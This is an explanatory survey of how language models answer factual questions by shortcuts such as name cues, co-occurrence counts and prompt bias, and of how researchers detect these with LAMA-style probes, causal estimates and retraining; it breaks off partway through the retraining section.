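# Shortcut heuristics in factual question answering and how to detect them

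## What counts as a shortcut in factual question answering?

In factual question answering, a shortcut (or shortcut heuristic) is a way of reaching an answer that uses only part of what the question asks. For example, a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored the birthplace of Lindgren, who wrote the Pippi Longstocking books, during training. Or it may use a shortcut and produce "Sweden" for nearly anyone whose name sounds Swedish. Both methods give the right answer for Lindgren, but the shortcut gives the wrong one for someone with a Swedish-sounding name who was born in Minnesota. A user cannot predict that error from the answer about Lindgren.

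### How models pick up facts, and how researchers ask for them

A language model assigns probabilities to words on the basis of other words. Most models learn to do this by predicting the next word over a very large collection of text, so that the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its words:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the early research, learned a variant of next-word prediction. Its developers blanked out words in sentences and trained it to restore them from the words on both sides. Neither task treats facts differently from other patterns in text. A model gets better at predicting "France" after "Paris is the capital of" if it stores the fact or if it learns anything else that tends to go with "France", and training rewards both equally. Developers call this stage pretraining. Most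 current models then go through post-training, which refines the text predictor into a model that answers questions.

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) uses an example in which Paris is the subject, "is the capital of" is the relation and France is the object. The object is usually the answer. A relation can be worded in many ways, and a wording with gaps for the subject and object, such as "X is the capital of Y", is called a pattern. Filling the first gap with Paris and leaving the second open turns this pattern into a test question.

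In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA, an influential fill-in-the-gap test of factual knowledge. They wrote one pattern per relation, kept only facts whose object was a single word, and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the gap correctly. On the largest part of LAMA, some 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, the larger version of BERT ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, which was impressive in 2019 for a model that nobody had trained to answer questions. They also calculated that always giving the most common object of each relation, whatever the subject, would score 22.0%. A rule that ignores the subject could therefore get about two thirds of BERT's score, though this doesn't show that BERT followed such a rule. The comparison is also a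 little unfair to BERT, because the rule took its frequencies from the test answers themselves. Petroni and colleagues warned, about BERT's lead on another part of LAMA, that "this does not mean it does so for the right reasons".

Later tests replaced sentence completion with direct questions. Models answer the questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) without tools. Their performance is nearly perfect with tools, so the test is useful only for measuring what a model has stored. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives separate scores for answering from memory, with a search engine and from a supplied document. The best model in its comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.4% on the memory questions. These questions all have answers in Wikipedia and were all difficult for a set of open-source models. The difficulty filter probably also removed many questions whose answers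 can be guessed from a name or because they are common, though that was not its purpose.

A correct answer means something different when the question comes with a supporting text. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) placed a relevant passage before each LAMA-style question and found that it helped BERT mainly when the passage contained the answer or enough information for BERT to reconstruct it. Such correct answers are evidence that the model used the passage, but little evidence that it had memorized the fact. Shortcuts are a more serious problem when questions are asked without a text.

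### A definition by dependence

A model has taken a shortcut if its answer would stay the same after a change to some part of the question that should affect it. When a model recalls a fact, its answer depends on both the subject and the relation. For example, if a model answers "France" when asked which country Paris is in, its answer should change to "Italy" if the question names Rome instead, and to "the Seine" if the question asks which river runs through Paris.

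"Ought to matter" carries a lot of weight here. Rewording a question should leave the answer alone, so steadiness under rewording is a virtue. The change also has to be one that alters the right answer. Lindgren was born in Sweden and died there too, and a model that says "Sweden" to both questions has given nothing away. A better probe is the completion "Barack Obama was born in". Elazar and colleagues ask whether a model simply picks the place that turns up most often near Obama's name, Chicago in their illustration, and ignores the word "born". (They sort such cues by what the model ignores: the subject, the relation, or, when it completes a memorised sentence, any other way of wording the fact.)

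This definition is close to a condition that the philosopher Robert Nozick defended, called sensitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) explains that a belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it were it false. Applying Nozick's condition means considering how the belief would change if the facts were different. Researchers can't change Lindgren's birthplace to Norway, and an already trained model would still answer "Sweden" if they could, so they vary the question instead.

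The term "shortcut" comes from a wider literature on neural networks. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use it for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by position. They also describe real cases. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. Another, for pneumonia, had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, in part from a metal marker on the scan, and combined this with each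 hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

Geirhos and colleagues list the "Clever Hans effect" among the forerunners of shortcut learning. It is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but the same check would wrongly accept that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge". Four models with high scores on the ordinary test mostly scored below 10% on sentences where rules like this mislead, while random guessing would have scored 50%.

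*Shortcut* has no agreed formal definition. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes it and related terms as mostly informal, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still reports the lack of a unified definition. The latter proposes one for two-way classification that compares a pair of features by the model's performance where they conflict. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", which is a problem for images, since perhaps texture is a fair way to recognise a cat. Factual questions are easier because, once the subject and relation are specified, there is little room for argument about what the answer should depend on.

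### Four routes to "Sweden"

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses the Lindgren example to distinguish recall, shortcuts and guesswork. Reasoning from other facts is a fourth way to reach an answer.

With fact recall, the model has stored an association between Lindgren's birth and Sweden. With reasoning, it has stored that she was born in Vimmerby and that Vimmerby is in Sweden, and it combines the two facts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, contrasts this with direct links from question to answer that skip the middle fact. With a shortcut, the model answers from the Swedish sound of the name alone, or from how often "Sweden" appears near "Lindgren". With a lucky guess, the model has little information except that the answer should be a country, and happens to give the right one.

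A shortcut differs from a guess because it exploits a real regularity, so it beats chance and tends to produce the same answer each time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Saynova and colleagues use consistency across rewordings to separate guesses from other answers when they assemble their test prompts.

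A single answer may not fit neatly into one of these types. A model could weakly recall Lindgren's biography and also favour Sweden because of her name, with neither influence strong enough to determine the answer alone. A model may also store a fact without using it. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) had models compare pairs, such as two rivers by length, and found that surface cues predicted the smaller models' choices better than those models' own numerical estimates did.

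Accuracy does not distinguish between the routes to a correct answer, because they all get the same score. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives the example of a person who correctly names French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, which could be guessed because Jean is a typical French name. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the same person says Italian. The smaller version of BERT gave the same two answers. When Poerner and colleagues removed the LAMA questions in which the name revealed the answer, the model's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

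A variant of BERT that replaced the spelling of each person's or thing's name with a learned code lost less than one point on the same reduced set (29.1% to 28.2%), so it is unlikely that the remaining questions were simply harder.

Cao and colleagues got a similar result by changing the mix of right answers. They built a dataset with LAMA's relations in which each possible object was the right answer equally often, and the larger BERT's score dropped from 30.36% to 16.47%. Rarer objects may well be harder to recall, so the drop alone is weak evidence of a shortcut. The stronger evidence is that the distribution of BERT's answers hardly changed. For an average relation, the five most common right answers now covered under 8% of the questions, but BERT's five most frequent answers still covered 52%.

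### When a shortcut is a sensible guess

Not every shortcut is a fault. Elazar and colleagues point out that if a model never learned where Enrico Fermi was born, his name is a good reason to say Rome, and a good model should use it. Petroni and colleagues give a similar example. When asked for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT ranked Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna highest. The correct answer is Florence, but all five are excellent guesses, far better than cities chosen at random.

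Answers based on a person's name are still guesses, even when they are correct. Fermi was born in Rome, so guessing "Rome" from his name gives the right answer, and there is a reasonable statistical basis for it. But the guess would still have been "Rome" if he had been born in Milan and every biography said so, whereas an answer from recall would have been "Milan".

LAMA's definition of knowing does not distinguish knowing a fact from guessing it correctly. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compare it with five definitions from philosophy and note that LAMA's requires only one correct completion, even if the model names Berlin as Germany's capital in one wording and Hamburg in another. The definitions they review that rule out lucky guesses do so for different reasons. On one view, a guess is not a belief because beliefs must be consistent with and supported by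 other beliefs, while on another it is a belief without justification.

Elazar and colleagues do not accept ignorance as an excuse for the models they tested, since the facts in question came from Wikipedia and the models had trained on Wikipedia. This seems too strict, because a model can fail to learn a fact that occurs in its training text. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of these facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. For someone with a single obscure mention, a guess from the name may be the best the model can do. It is still fair to fault the model for not saying that the answer is a guess. "Probably Rome, judging by the name" would be fine. Kalai and colleagues attribute the lack of such caveats to scoring. Most tests give one point for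 a right answer and none for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

Models can also take shortcuts on multiple-choice tests, where they often beat chance when given only the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a bad shortcut. Or it might work out that the other items do not degrade, infer that the missing question is about recycling, and answer that. Both approaches earn the same score, but *BenchMarker* reasonably treats the second as much less of a problem.

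A model's score doesn't show how it reached its answers, so researchers use four kinds of test to find out. They count how often the words of a question and its answer occur together in the training text, and check whether those counts account for the model's answers. They change the question in a way that should, or should not, change the answer, as *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) did by inserting negations into LAMA's sentences. They hide part of the question, such as the subject, and check whether the model still gives the same answer. Or they switch off the model's internal parts one at a time to find out which ones the answer depends on.

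## Which cues can stand in for knowing the fact?

A cue is the feature of a question, or of the training text, that a shortcut relies on. Some cues come from frequency. If "Toronto" often appears near "Canada" in the training text, a model will readily produce "Toronto" when a question mentions Canada. Other cues are surface features of the question, such as an Italian-looking name. Different cues lead to wrong answers on different questions, so a test that detects reliance on one cue can miss reliance on another.

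### Three cues from the training text

Elazar and colleagues define three cues by what the model would have picked up in training. For a question that consists of a pattern p and a subject s, they are:

- The exact-match cue. The model has memorised a sentence and gives the object that stood in it. It answers o if the training text contains the pattern with s and o in its gaps.
- The pattern-object cue. The model gives the object that appears most often with the pattern, whatever the subject. It answers with the o that has the largest count n(p, o).
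- The subject-object cue. The model gives the object that appears most often with the subject, whatever the pattern. It answers with the o that has the largest count n(s, o).

Fact recall, by contrast, should give the same object for every pattern that expresses the relation.

The pattern-object cue leaves out the subject, and the subject-object cue leaves out the relation. The exact-match cue is different, because a model that relies on it responds to both subject and relation. If the question names Australia instead of Canada, the memorised sentence about Canada no longer fits. But the model also responds to wording that shouldn't matter, such as the choice between "is the capital of" and "has its capital in". Elazar and colleagues include this cue because such a model has stored a string of words, not a link from subject and relation to object, and will probably fail on a paraphrase. They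 apply the cue so strictly that one extra comma makes a different sentence, and they suspect that a looser rule would find more of this kind of memorisation.

*PretrainRL* (2026) suggests how ordinary training could produce the pattern-object cue. Suppose two facts share a relation, and one appears 200 times as often as the other in the training text. A model that gives the common fact's object in both cases predicts the right word 200 times out of 201, so training does very little to make its predictions depend on the subject.

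### The capital of Canada

*Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) illustrates the subject-object cue with the prompt "The capital of Canada is". In its invented counts, Canada appears with Toronto 246 times, Ottawa 19 times and London 8 times. A model that relies on these counts answers "Toronto".

We can compare all three cues by inventing a few more assumptions. Suppose that, of the four sentences in the table below, the training text contains only the first, completed with "Ottawa". Suppose also that the most common object is Paris for "The capital of X is Y", Rome for "X has its capital in Y" and Tokyo for "The largest city in X is Y". Finally, suppose that Australia appears with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

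| Question | Exact match | Pattern-object | Subject-object | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Canada is … | Ottawa | Paris | Toronto | Ottawa |
| Canada has its capital in … (paraphrase) | no answer | Rome | Toronto | Ottawa |
| The largest city in Canada is … (other relation) | no answer | Tokyo | Toronto | Toronto |
| The capital of Australia is … (other subject) | no answer | Paris | Sydney | Canberra |

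"No answer" means that no memorised sentence fits, so the model has to fall back on something else.

If a model answers "Ottawa" to the original question, it may have recalled the fact or completed a memorised sentence. The paraphrase distinguishes the two, because only a model that recalls the fact will still answer Ottawa. Changing the relation exposes the subject-object cue, since a model relying on it answers Toronto for both Canada's capital and its largest city. Toronto is the largest city, so someone who asked only about the largest city would credit the model with knowing the answer. Changing the subject exposes the pattern-object cue, since a model relying on it answers Paris for the capital of both Canada and Australia.

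Each change also leaves some cues undetected. Changing the subject changes the subject-object answer from Toronto to Sydney, so a model can respond to the subject and still be taking a shortcut. The paraphrase changes the pattern-object answer from Paris to Rome, so an answer that changes with the wording doesn't prove that the model had memorised a sentence.

When a fact is very well known, it is hard to tell whether a model is recalling it or using one of these cues. For example, the full sentence "Paris is the capital of France" occurs word for word in the text that Elazar and colleagues searched, which was Wikipedia and a collection of books. France is also the most common object for the pattern, and Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France, against 3,042 with Germany. All three cues therefore give "France", as does recall. People tend to try out models with famous facts, but these reveal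 little about how a model works.

The subject-object cue is often right for less famous facts too. Kang and Choi tested a rule that picks the candidate that appears with the subject in the most documents in the Pile, the 800-gigabyte text collection on which the open models in their study had trained. When they limited the candidates to objects that are right answers for the relation, the rule got about 60% of LAMA's facts right, which matched GPT-J, the largest model they compared it with.

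The limit on candidates matters because the word most often found near "Canada" is probably not a city, and a rule that had to choose from the whole vocabulary would give many silly answers. A model that uses the subject-object cue must therefore still get the type of answer from the relation, so "ignoring the relation" means ignoring everything else about it. Elazar and colleagues restrict the candidates in a similar way, on the grounds that language models are good at getting the type right.

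When the cue is wrong, models make errors like the Toronto one. GPT-J answered that Google owns Bell Labs. The owner is Nokia, but Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in only 1,744. The model also answered that *La Promesse* was created in France, which appears with it in 3,420 documents, instead of Belgium, which appears with it in 87. Kang and Choi chose these cases as illustrations, and they don't establish that the counts caused the errors.

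The misleading association can also come from words in the question other than the subject's name. In an example from *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a model wrongly answered "Association for Computing Machinery" to a question about the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve. The paper measures association by Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of texts that contain both terms by the number that contain either. The phrase "computer scientist" scored 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. Adve's name scored 0.0006 with the wrong answer, so checking the name alone would have missed the likely source of the error.

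### Why the cues compete

On "The capital of Canada is", answering from the subject alone leads to Toronto and answering from the pattern alone leads to Paris, so a model can't follow both shortcuts. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a model relies on different cues for different inputs, and their results by relation fit this. On capital-city questions, the subject-object cue had a strong effect on BERT-type models and the pattern-object cue had almost none. This is probably because countries constantly appear with their capitals, while no single country dominates sentences about capitals. By contrast, the pattern-object cue had a strong effect on musical genre questions, where "jazz" is the right answer to over 70% of those in LAMA.

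A model need not follow one cue completely, though. It may combine several, and the strongest then decides the answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the probability of an answer y to a question z as a weighted sum:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) · P(y | z; k, t)

Here k is a salient feature of the question, called a key, and t is the task or relation that the model associates with it. Each pair of key and task favours some answer, and P(k, t | z) is the weight the model gives that pair. Hu and colleagues compare the pair that leads to the right answer with one that leads to a tempting wrong answer. Under their assumptions, the odds of the wrong answer over the right one are at least roughly the ratio of the two pairs' frequencies in training. The model can therefore give the answer favoured by a frequent association even when the question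 rules that answer out.

One of those assumptions, a very strong one, is that once the question has triggered recall of both pairs, the rest of the question does not shift the weight between them. But reading the question ought to shift that weight. Hu and colleagues say they adopted the assumption to simplify the mathematics, and they also give a version in which the question can shift the weights by a limited amount. Because the shift is limited, a large enough difference in frequency still decides the answer.

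In one example, a model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. The model may pick Einstein despite the "not" because he is so closely associated with special relativity.

Hu and colleagues built 2,925 questions of this kind about pairs of similar scientists, each with one decisive fact that excludes one of the pair. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, each at a lower and a higher reasoning level. Error rates ran from 2.5% to 37.2%. For each question, they also asked the models two separate questions about the decisive fact. Depending on the model and reasoning level, 36% to 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both of these correctly. When the prompt supplied profiles of both scientists, the models made no errors in six of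 the eight combinations of model and reasoning level, so they could follow the logic of the questions.

This is good evidence that a model can have a fact available and still contradict it in its answer. It is weaker evidence that word frequency causes these errors, because these companies do not publish their training text, so Hu and colleagues could not count the words in it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) similarly explains such errors by the relative strength of competing associations rather than the rarity of the fact alone.

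### Cues on the surface of the question

A model can use surface cues in a question without any statistics about the particular subject, so these cues work even for people who do not exist. Saynova and colleagues used a name generator to invent people, towns and bands, checked that Wikidata, a public database of facts, had no entry under those names, and put the names into ordinary factual questions. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, offered Japan as the citizenship of "Hirashima Hideyoshi", Canada as that of "Balo Windhair", and "Hell" as the place "Olre Hellspirit" came from. The model had no fact to recall, but it was not choosing at random, since each of these answers was among its top three for at least five wordings of the question.

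These three answers illustrate different cues. "Japan" follows from the apparent nationality of the name, and "Hell" from an overlap between the subject and the answer. "Canada" was an answer the model often gave to questions worded that way, and is unrelated to Balo Windhair.

Overlap, where the answer appears inside the subject's name, is the crudest of the three cues. The LAMA test includes "Fiat Multipla is produced by" and "Christmas Island is named after". When Poerner and colleagues removed the easily guessed questions from LAMA, they started with this kind, which made up 12% of all questions but 81% of those about manufacturers. Without them, scores fell from 29.2% to 22.3% for the smaller version of BERT and from 30.6% to 24.6% for the larger one.

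They then removed questions whose answers BERT could guess from a person's name. For each part of a name, such as "Jean" and "Marais", they had BERT complete the sentence "[X] is a common name in the following language". For questions about birthplace or nationality, they had it fill in a city or country instead. If the right answer was among BERT's top three for any part of the name, they deleted the question. This removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality. The two BERT scores fell again, to 20.2% and 23.0%.

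So more than three quarters of the total drop came from answers that BERT could copy out of the question, and the rest from names that suggest a nationality. The share for names probably understates their effect where they are relevant, because the name filter covered only seven relations and the score is an average over all of them. Poerner and colleagues give more examples like Daniel Ceccaldi's, all of them French-speaking actors. The smaller BERT gave Albanian as the native language of Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

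Both filters remove questions that BERT could answer from a cue, whether or not it did, so they don't measure exactly how often BERT used one. The name filter deleted the question about Jean Marais's native language because "Jean" is a French name, and would have done so even if BERT had learned the answer from a biography.

Prompt bias, the tendency of a question's wording to draw a particular answer whatever the subject, is harder to see in a single question. Cao and colleagues tested for it in 2021 by giving BERT questions with the subject blanked out. They found that its answers to LAMA-style questions depended more on the wording than on stored knowledge. This helps to explain why BERT's score nearly halved on their dataset of evenly balanced answers, where no single answer could be right very often.

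Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, show how strongly a prompt's wording alone can favour one answer. When they gave the smaller BERT the sentence "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion" with both gaps blank, it gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. They also calculated that a model that ignored the subject and always gave the favoured answer for each wording would get 5.2% of the questions right with LAMA's original wordings, and 16.5% with wordings from OptiPrompt, a method that tunes prompts automatically to raise the score. On Cao and colleagues' balanced dataset, both figures were below 2%.

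These figures cast doubt on some of the progress reported on LAMA. In Xu and colleagues' version of the test, where the model chose from a list of answers of the right type, OptiPrompt had raised the smaller BERT's score from 37.1% to 49.4%. On the balanced dataset, it raised the score by only about three points, from 20.0% to 23.1%. Most of the apparent improvement in retrieving facts from BERT seems to have come from prompts that encoded the common answers.

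Prompt bias can also hide knowledge. Xu and colleagues took the model's internal representation of a question, a long list of numbers from its last layer, subtracted the representation of the same question without its subject, and had the model produce an answer from the difference. BERT originally gave the religion of Albanians as "Christian" but answered "Muslim" after the subtraction, and its answer for the developer of iChat changed from Intel to Apple. The model evidently had the association with the right answer, but the wording of the question had outweighed it.

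Prompt bias resembles the pattern-object cue, but it is defined by the model's answers when the prompt has no subject, whereas the cue is defined by counts in the training text. The two will often coincide, but they can differ, for example if the model favours a word because it is common everywhere rather than because it is common with that pattern.

Surface cues are common even in questions that researchers have used to study genuine recall. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 questions from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. Their filters detected a surface cue that could account for the answer in 510 of them. The wording alone could explain 335 of these answers, the name alone could explain 155, and either one could explain the remaining 20.

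When a question comes with a supporting text, the model can also pick an answer based on where it appears in that text. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) lists several such shortcuts, including choosing a phrase close to words from the question and choosing the first name of the right type, such as the first person mentioned when the question begins with "Who".

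A model may use popularity as a cue and favour a famous candidate over an obscure one, though popularity did not explain the errors about scientists that Hu and colleagues found. When a question names its options, a model may use order of mention and favour whichever comes first or last. It can also use sentence structure if questions with a certain grammatical form nearly always had the same kind of answer in training.

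## Do word counts in the training data cause the answers?

Words that often appear together in text tend to be related in fact. If a model is asked which country Paris is in, "France" is both the correct answer and the country with the highest count of appearances alongside "Paris", so the model could have used the count or recalled the fact. The truth of the fact is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause (the count) and the outcome (the answer) and so can make one look like the cause of the other. Even a very strong correlation between counts and answers therefore does not show which explanation is right.

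The obvious experiment is to retrain the model on text with different word counts and see whether its answers change. Elazar and colleagues judged this impractical for large models, so they tried to estimate the result from a single trained model and its training text. Other researchers have since retrained models on a limited scale.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Elazar and colleagues began with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow stands for a direct influence and a missing arrow means there is assumed to be no direct influence. In their graph, facts about the world influence how often a subject and an object appear together. Facts, counts and patterns produce the sentences of the training text, the text shapes the model, and the model and the question produce the answer. They based the graph on their understanding of this process, so all their estimates depend on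 the graph being right.

The graph determines which confounders to adjust for, and a standard formula, the backdoor adjustment, does the adjusting:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

For the subject-object cue, X records whether an object is the one that appears most often with the subject, and Y records whether the model gives that object as its answer. The expression do(X = x) means that someone sets X to the value x, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. Z stands for the confounders and z for one combination of their values. The formula compares cases that share the same z, then averages over all values of z, weighting each by how common it is. Epidemiologists do the same when they compare smokers with non-smokers of the same age and average over the ages.

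Z differs by cue. For exact matches, it contains the pattern, whether the triple is a true fact, and the subject-object count. For the pattern-object cue, it is whether the complete sentence appeared in the training text. For the subject-object cue, it is only the count, sorted into five bins from "at most 1" to "more than 1,000".

They took objects from the correct answers to other questions about the same relation, so that the objects were of the right type. They then used matching, which pairs each treated case (one where the cue points to the object) with a control case that is as similar as possible, except that the cue does not point to its object. For the subject-object cue, the treated object is the one that appears most often with the subject, and the control is the next most frequent, with the same subject and pattern. For example, Apple's browser Safari appears in 269 sentences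 with Apple and 256 with Google, so Apple is the treated object and Google is the control.

An answer of "Apple" to "Safari is a product of" reveals little, since it is correct. Elazar and colleagues therefore wrote 194 "anti-patterns" for 35 relations. These are sentences that call for the same type of answer but probably not the same answer, such as "Safari was sold to". A model that still says "Apple" is apparently ignoring the relation. (In their example the answer was "Boeing", which is silly but does not follow the cue.)

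The result is an average treatment effect:

ATE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

E is the average, so this difference is how much more often the model gives an object when the cue points to it than when it does not. The paper has the two terms in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since that order would make its positive results negative.

Suppose the model gives the treated object in 300 of 1,000 treated cases and the control object in 115 of 1,000 matched controls. The effect is 0.300 − 0.115 = 0.185, or 18.5 percentage points. The real calculation takes this difference separately for each value of the confounders, then averages the results.

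### What the estimates were

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to 32 BERT-era models, all trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern-object | Subject-object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 further BERT-base models (mean) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
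| ALBERT, four sizes (range) | 4.24–6.32 | 3.10–8.15 | 13.95–16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

Results varied little across the 25 additional BERT models, which were trained with different random starting weights and data orders, so the effects are not specific to one training run.

RoBERTa reverses the order of the two larger effects. Its subject-object effect is less than a third of BERT-base's, although the subject-object counts are the same, so counts alone don't determine which cue a model learns. Elazar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the difference may arise because BERT and ALBERT were also trained to judge how two sentences fit together and RoBERTa was not.

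The effects also differ greatly between relations, which the averages don't show. Across the 25 BERT models, the subject-object effect was 57.73 points for manufacturers, 57.64 for capital-of and 50.78 for continents, but only 1.93 for place of birth and 0.01 for occupation. The paper's example of Obama and Chicago concerns place of birth, a relation for which the cue hardly matters by this estimate. The pattern-object effect exceeded 50 points for musical genre and for membership of organisations, but was 0.41 for capital-of. Exact match, the weakest cue overall, still had an effect of 42 points for religion.

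Three controls help to interpret these numbers. A rule that always follows the cue scores 100 by construction. An oracle that always gives the correct answer scores 1.62 for exact match, 0 for pattern-object and 0.23 for subject-object. Untrained models with random weights mostly score near zero, though one reached 3.58 on the pattern-object cue. The subject-object effects are far larger than the oracle and random-weight scores. The smallest effects are less certain, because the oracle's 1.62 for exact match is more than half of BERT-base's 2.95.

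### How far to trust them

The formula adjusts only for confounders included in the causal graph. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that an unobserved confounder would bias the results, and they leave estimating the size of that bias to later work. One candidate is a word's overall frequency, which the subject-object formula does not adjust for. A model that favours common words will favour "France" for Paris because "France" is common, even if the model has not linked the two.

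That formula also does not adjust for truth, the confounder that made the problem hard. Its bins are so wide that Paris–France and Paris–Germany both fall into the top one, although Paris shares about ten times as many sentences with France as with Germany. Separating true pairs from frequent ones therefore depends mostly on the anti-patterns. The oracle's score of 0.23 suggests that they do this well across all relations combined, but the paper does not give the oracle's score for each relation. Its example rows are also puzzling, because the correct answer "Apple" for Safari counts as following the cue, while the correct answer "France" for Paris does not. Such choices could considerably affect the 57.64 points for capital-of, where the most frequent country is usually the right one.

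Another difficulty is that many anti-patterns are negations, such as "X is not the capital of Y". A model that has stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France could fail to process the "not" and answer "France". The method would attribute this answer to the subject-object cue. Ignoring part of the question is a shortcut, but it is not evidence that a word count produced the answer.

Elazar and colleagues also read too much into the size of the effect when they write that 18.54% of BERT-base's predictions will be based on the most frequent companion. In the invented example above, the model gave that companion 300 times, and 185 is only the difference from the controls. That difference is a net figure, so any cases where a high count made the object less likely would cancel some of the cases where it made the object more likely. Even without such cases, it would be a share of a specially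 constructed set of questions, including many odd ones like "Paris is not the capital of", rather than of BERT's answers in general. The safer reading is that, if the graph is right, being the subject's most frequent companion raises an object's chance of being BERT-base's answer by about 18.5 points on these questions.

I would put it no more strongly than that, though the effect is too large and too consistent across BERT models to dismiss.

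### Rare facts and larger models

Kang and Choi studied four open GPT-type models, ranging from 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 6 billion, far more than BERT has. For each LAMA fact, they calculated what share of the Pile documents containing the subject also contained the object. Models of all four sizes answered correctly less often when this share was lower.

After further training on 70% of the facts, the models scored higher on the rest, but the correlation remained. It remained even for the facts in the 70%, so the models had trouble with pairs that were rare in the Pile despite just being trained on the answers.

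Their analysis of errors bears more directly on shortcuts. In 38% of the errors of GPT-J, the largest of the four, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one. The figure rose from 0% for facts whose right answer appeared most often with the subject to 95% for the rarest facts, whose right answer appeared with it least often. Much of that rise is expected, because if the right answer almost never appears with the subject, nearly any plausible wrong answer will have a higher count. On the rarest facts, GPT-J's answers appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average, against 1% for the right answers, which is better evidence that the model tends to give answers that often appear with the subject. But a model that confused someone's birthplace with the city where they worked would produce the same pattern.

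Kang and Choi also tried to remove the bias by leaving up to half of the facts out of the further training, starting with those whose subject and object were most strongly associated. GPT-J then learned the rare facts in the training set better and the common ones worse, but it did no better on rare facts outside that set. One would expect this if the model had never learned those facts, since training on other facts can't teach them.

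Rarity can lower accuracy without any shortcut. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention the same people, places or things as a question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the number of such documents, in models of up to 176 billion parameters. Ordinary learning would produce the same pattern, because a model trained on a fact more often has more chances to store it. The result therefore supports the claim that repetition helps a model learn a fact, but it does not show whether the model answers from the count instead of the fact.

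Recall, too, depends on more than the number of mentions. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes controlled experiments on synthetic text in which models could recall facts after further training only if the earlier training text had stated those facts in several different wordings.

### Changing the training text

Retraining avoids the main weakness of Elazar and colleagues' method, because the researchers set the counts themselves. Kandpal and colleagues deleted every document in which the key terms of any question in a chosen set appeared together, which removed 30% of the training text, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewriting History* that deleting so much text also changes the training data's topics and general word frequencies.

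Nadkarni and colleagues made a much smaller change. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published the training text, its order and many intermediate versions of the models. They looked for facts that a model first got right at a particular point in training and went back to the version just before that point. They then replaced the documents that mentioned both a fact's subject and its object with unrelated documents, and repeated that stretch of training. They replaced between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents.

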